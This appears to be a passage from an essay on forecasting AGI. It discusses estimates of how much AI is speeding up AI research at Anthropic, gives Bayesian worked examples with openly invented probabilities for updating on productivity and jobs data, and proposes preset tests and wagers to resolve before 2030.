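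Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple what it did before.

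Researchers are only one input to software progress, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If the two inputs matter equally and the computing power follows its old trend, tripling software progress takes a ninefold increase in research labor:

√9 × √1 = 3

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic staff suggest a factor of about 12. She writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

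Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

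To triple software progress with labor alone, AI would have to multiply labor by 3^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 7.4. If research computing also triples relative to its old trend, tripling labor is enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once research computing is included. If so, further acceleration would depend more on chips and less on AI improving itself.

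Benjamin Todd expects faster progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast rests on a short trend, but it is specific enough to be proved wrong within about a year.

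### Economic tests that remain before AGI

The research-first view makes productivity and employment nearly useless as tests until AI leaves the laboratory. It still has implications for the AI industry, because laboratories need money for research. Patel says that Anthropic and OpenAI used to depend on investors but increasingly pay for new computing power out of revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Two more years of such growth would be hard to explain unless customers found AI extremely useful.

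Slower revenue growth would be harder to interpret. Patel reports that Anthropic is adding revenue more slowly than it did early in the year, and takes this as a sign that the company is moving computing power to research. But growth would also slow if customers were losing interest. Chip rental prices can distinguish between these explanations. If laboratories are holding back computing power from customers because research is worth more than sales, they should be paying ever higher prices to rent chips. Slow revenue growth together with falling rental prices would count against the view that laboratories are putting research first.

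Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives another reason to expect visible effects. Research has economic value mainly because it raises productivity, so Epoch AI looks at how much past productivity growth came from research. It concludes that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, even after AI can do everything people can. A laboratory that used AGI only for research would give up most of that value. It might do so for a year to stay ahead of rivals, but investors seem unlikely to accept this for five years.

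The research-first view mostly postpones the economic tests. If AI automates research at the end of 2027 and AGI follows a year later, customers could have AGI by mid-2029, and statistics published before 2030 would cover only a few months of use. Ordinary growth in 2028 would be consistent with this view, but if growth were still ordinary in 2032, that would need another explanation.

### A worked example

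Someone might give a 30 percent chance to AGI by the end of 2028 and, if it arrives, an even chance that firms adopt it quickly. All the probabilities in this example are invented. "Ordinary" productivity growth means less than 3 percent a year. Annual growth normally varies by about 1.5 points around an average of 2.2 percent, so without AGI, growth has roughly a 70 percent chance of being ordinary in a single year and about an 80 percent chance when averaged over three years.

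| | Starting credence | Chance of ordinary growth in 2027 | Credence after it | Chance of ordinary average, 2027–29 | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by end of 2028, fast adoption | 15% | 60% | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| AGI by end of 2028, slow adoption | 15% | 70% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| No AGI by then | 70% | 70% | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| **AGI by end of 2028, total** | **30%** | | **28%** | | **19%** |

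An ordinary 2027 lowers the credence in AGI by only 2 points, because growth would probably be ordinary that year anyway. Three ordinary years lower it by 11. The calculation for the three-year average starts again from the original credences, since the average already includes 2027:

(15 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.70) ÷ (15 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.70 + 70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.19

Almost all of the lost probability comes from the combination of AGI and fast adoption, which drops from 15 percent to 4. AGI with slow adoption stays at 15 percent. This person should therefore become somewhat less confident that AGI arrived and much less confident that firms adopt AGI quickly. The chance of fast adoption, given AGI, falls from 50 percent to 22.

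The result depends heavily on how likely someone initially thought fast adoption would be. Someone who thought it 90 percent likely, given AGI, would have to lower their credence in AGI from 30 percent to 12 percent after three years of ordinary statistics. Someone who thought it 10 percent likely would lower theirs only to 26 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows a rough check of the invented example against real forecasts. In the economists' pooled forecasts for annual GDP growth through 2029, the middle 80 percent of outcomes runs from 0.7 to 4.6 percent overall and from 1.2 to 6.4 percent if AI progress is rapid. Simple curves fitted to those ranges put the chance of growth below 3 percent at about 60 percent overall and 35 to 40 percent under rapid progress. Someone who initially gave rapid progress a 30 percent chance should lower that to about 20 percent after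 seeing growth below 3 percent. This is close to the result in the invented example, although the survey's rapid scenario also includes capable robots.

### How a job forecast can fail without the AGI date

Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs depends on capability, adoption and replacement all at once. If these conditions are independent and nothing else would eliminate the jobs, the probability of the forecast, *P*, is the product of the three probabilities. When the forecast fails, the doubt about every condition grows by the same factor:

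doubt afterwards = doubt before ÷ (1 − *P*)

Suppose an insider is 95 percent sure that AI will be capable enough in time, 75 percent sure that firms will adopt it and 70 percent sure that they will use it to replace people. If these are independent, the chance that all three happen is about 50 percent. If the expected signal doesn't appear, the insider's doubt about each one should double, so the doubt about capability rises from 5 to 10 percent.

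| Condition | Confidence before | Confidence after the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable enough | 95% | 90% |
| Firms adopt it in time | 75% | 50% |
| They use it to replace people | 70% | 40% |

The insider can reasonably keep believing in the AGI date while giving up the other two beliefs. An outsider who shares the insider's view of firms but gives the AGI date only a 30 percent chance should lower that to 17 percent. The same failed forecast therefore weakens the outsider's confidence in the date more than the insider's, and the two could disagree in good faith about what it showed.

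An insider who responds this way should also change later forecasts. If they conclude in 2030 that firms adopt AI slowly or use it to help workers, it would be inconsistent for them to predict the loss of the same jobs by 2032 as confidently as before.

### How far a strong signal should move generalists

A productivity boom or a collapse in junior hiring would be evidence for insider timelines, but less capable AI could produce either. The Forecasting Research Institute's paper cites an estimate that computers added 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the late 1990s, when AGI was not close. Its economists expect TFP growth of 1.2 percent by 2030 overall and 2.0 percent if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 1 percent in 2025. A rise to 1.6 percent would roughly match the increase from computers but fall short of the forecast for rapid AI progress.

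A generalist forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 10 percent chance. This is a fairly typical starting point, since the superforecasters in the survey gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent. The probabilities below are again invented.

| Observation by 2029 | Chance if AGI is near | Chance otherwise | Credence in AGI by 2030 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortfall among young workers doubles from 19% to 38% | 50% | 25% | 18% |
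| Productivity grows more than 4% a year for two years | 30% | 6% | 36% |
| Unemployment rises 2 points in a year when GDP grows more than 4% | 10% | 0.5% | 69% |

The shortfall in entry-level employment changes the forecaster's estimate least, because remote work, a weak graduate market or ordinary AI could also widen it. Rapid productivity growth is less likely without very capable AI, though a recovery from a recession can produce it for a year or so.

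High unemployment alone would also be ambiguous. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* describes a wager on whether American unemployment will stay below 8 percent in 2027. Manheim bet that it would not, citing both shorter AI timelines and the growing risk of a recession. If he wins, the result won't show which reason was right. A large rise in unemployment during a boom would point much more clearly to automation, because output falls in a recession.

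Even that combination wouldn't prove that AGI was near. It might come from AI that could do customer service and bookkeeping very cheaply but little else. Forecasters would need to check what the systems could do before moving their AGI dates by 15 years.

### Tests to agree on in advance

Both sides can explain almost any result after the fact, so it would help to agree on the tests beforehand. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet with preset tests to Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027. DeBoer would win if the American economy was still "normal" on February 14, 2029, which required all 17 conditions he listed to hold. In a passage that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic indicators because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable" and AGI is not.

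DeBoer's thresholds are very wide. According to Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a prediction market page, he would lose his bet if unemployment exceeded 18 percent or productivity grew more than 8 percent in any year. Unemployment in Anthropic's extreme scenario is 11.9 percent at the start of 2030, so he could win on that condition in an economy almost nobody would call normal. Manifold users gave the unemployment condition an 89 percent chance of holding and the productivity condition a 78 percent chance.

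One condition has the opposite problem. DeBoer would also lose if a single official occupational category lost half its jobs, and zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, objected that some categories are small enough for this to happen anyway. A loss for that reason would be very weak evidence about AGI. Users of Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave all 17 conditions together a 61 percent chance of holding.

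Some other wagers resolve too late to be useful before 2030. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one about dramatic economic change by the end of 2044. Generalist forecasters would also expect AGI to be fairly close by then.

A useful test should state which claim it tests and set a threshold that one side thinks is clearly more likely to be reached than the other does. For example, a threshold of 3 percent TFP growth in 2028 would fall between the 1.9 percent implied by Anthropic's substantial scenario and the 5 percent implied by its extreme one. The two sides should also agree to use revised figures. If a government or the laboratories keep the most capable systems off the market for more than a year, low readings for jobs and productivity should no longer count against a predicted AGI date.

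The thresholds below are suggestions. Two of the tests concern AI companies directly, because the research-first view makes few predictions that can be checked against national statistics before AGI.

| Statistic | Threshold | Date | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measure of progress at Anthropic, repeated | No more than twice the 2024–25 rate | End of 2027 | AI will do nearly all AI research by then |
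| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, with chip rental prices | Revenue less than doubles in 2027 and rental prices fall | Early 2028 | Laboratories hold back computing power because research is worth more |
| Share of working hours in which people use AI, from surveys | Below 10% | End of 2028 | Firms adopt capable AI quickly |
| Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed jobs, from payroll records | Still above 80% of the mid-2026 rate | End of 2028 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs will go by May 2030 |
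| TFP growth in 2028 | Above 3% | Spring 2029 | AI will change the economy only slowly before 2030 |
| Unemployment and GDP | Unemployment rises 2 points in a year when GDP grows more than 4% | Any year to 2029 | AI will mostly help workers and not replace them |
| Labor productivity growth, 2027–29 average | Below 3% a year | Spring 2030 | AGI by the end of 2028 combined with fast adoption |
| Shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs since July 2025 | Below 25% | May 2030 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs will go by then |
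| Unemployment rate | Never reaches 10% | May 2030 | Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment |
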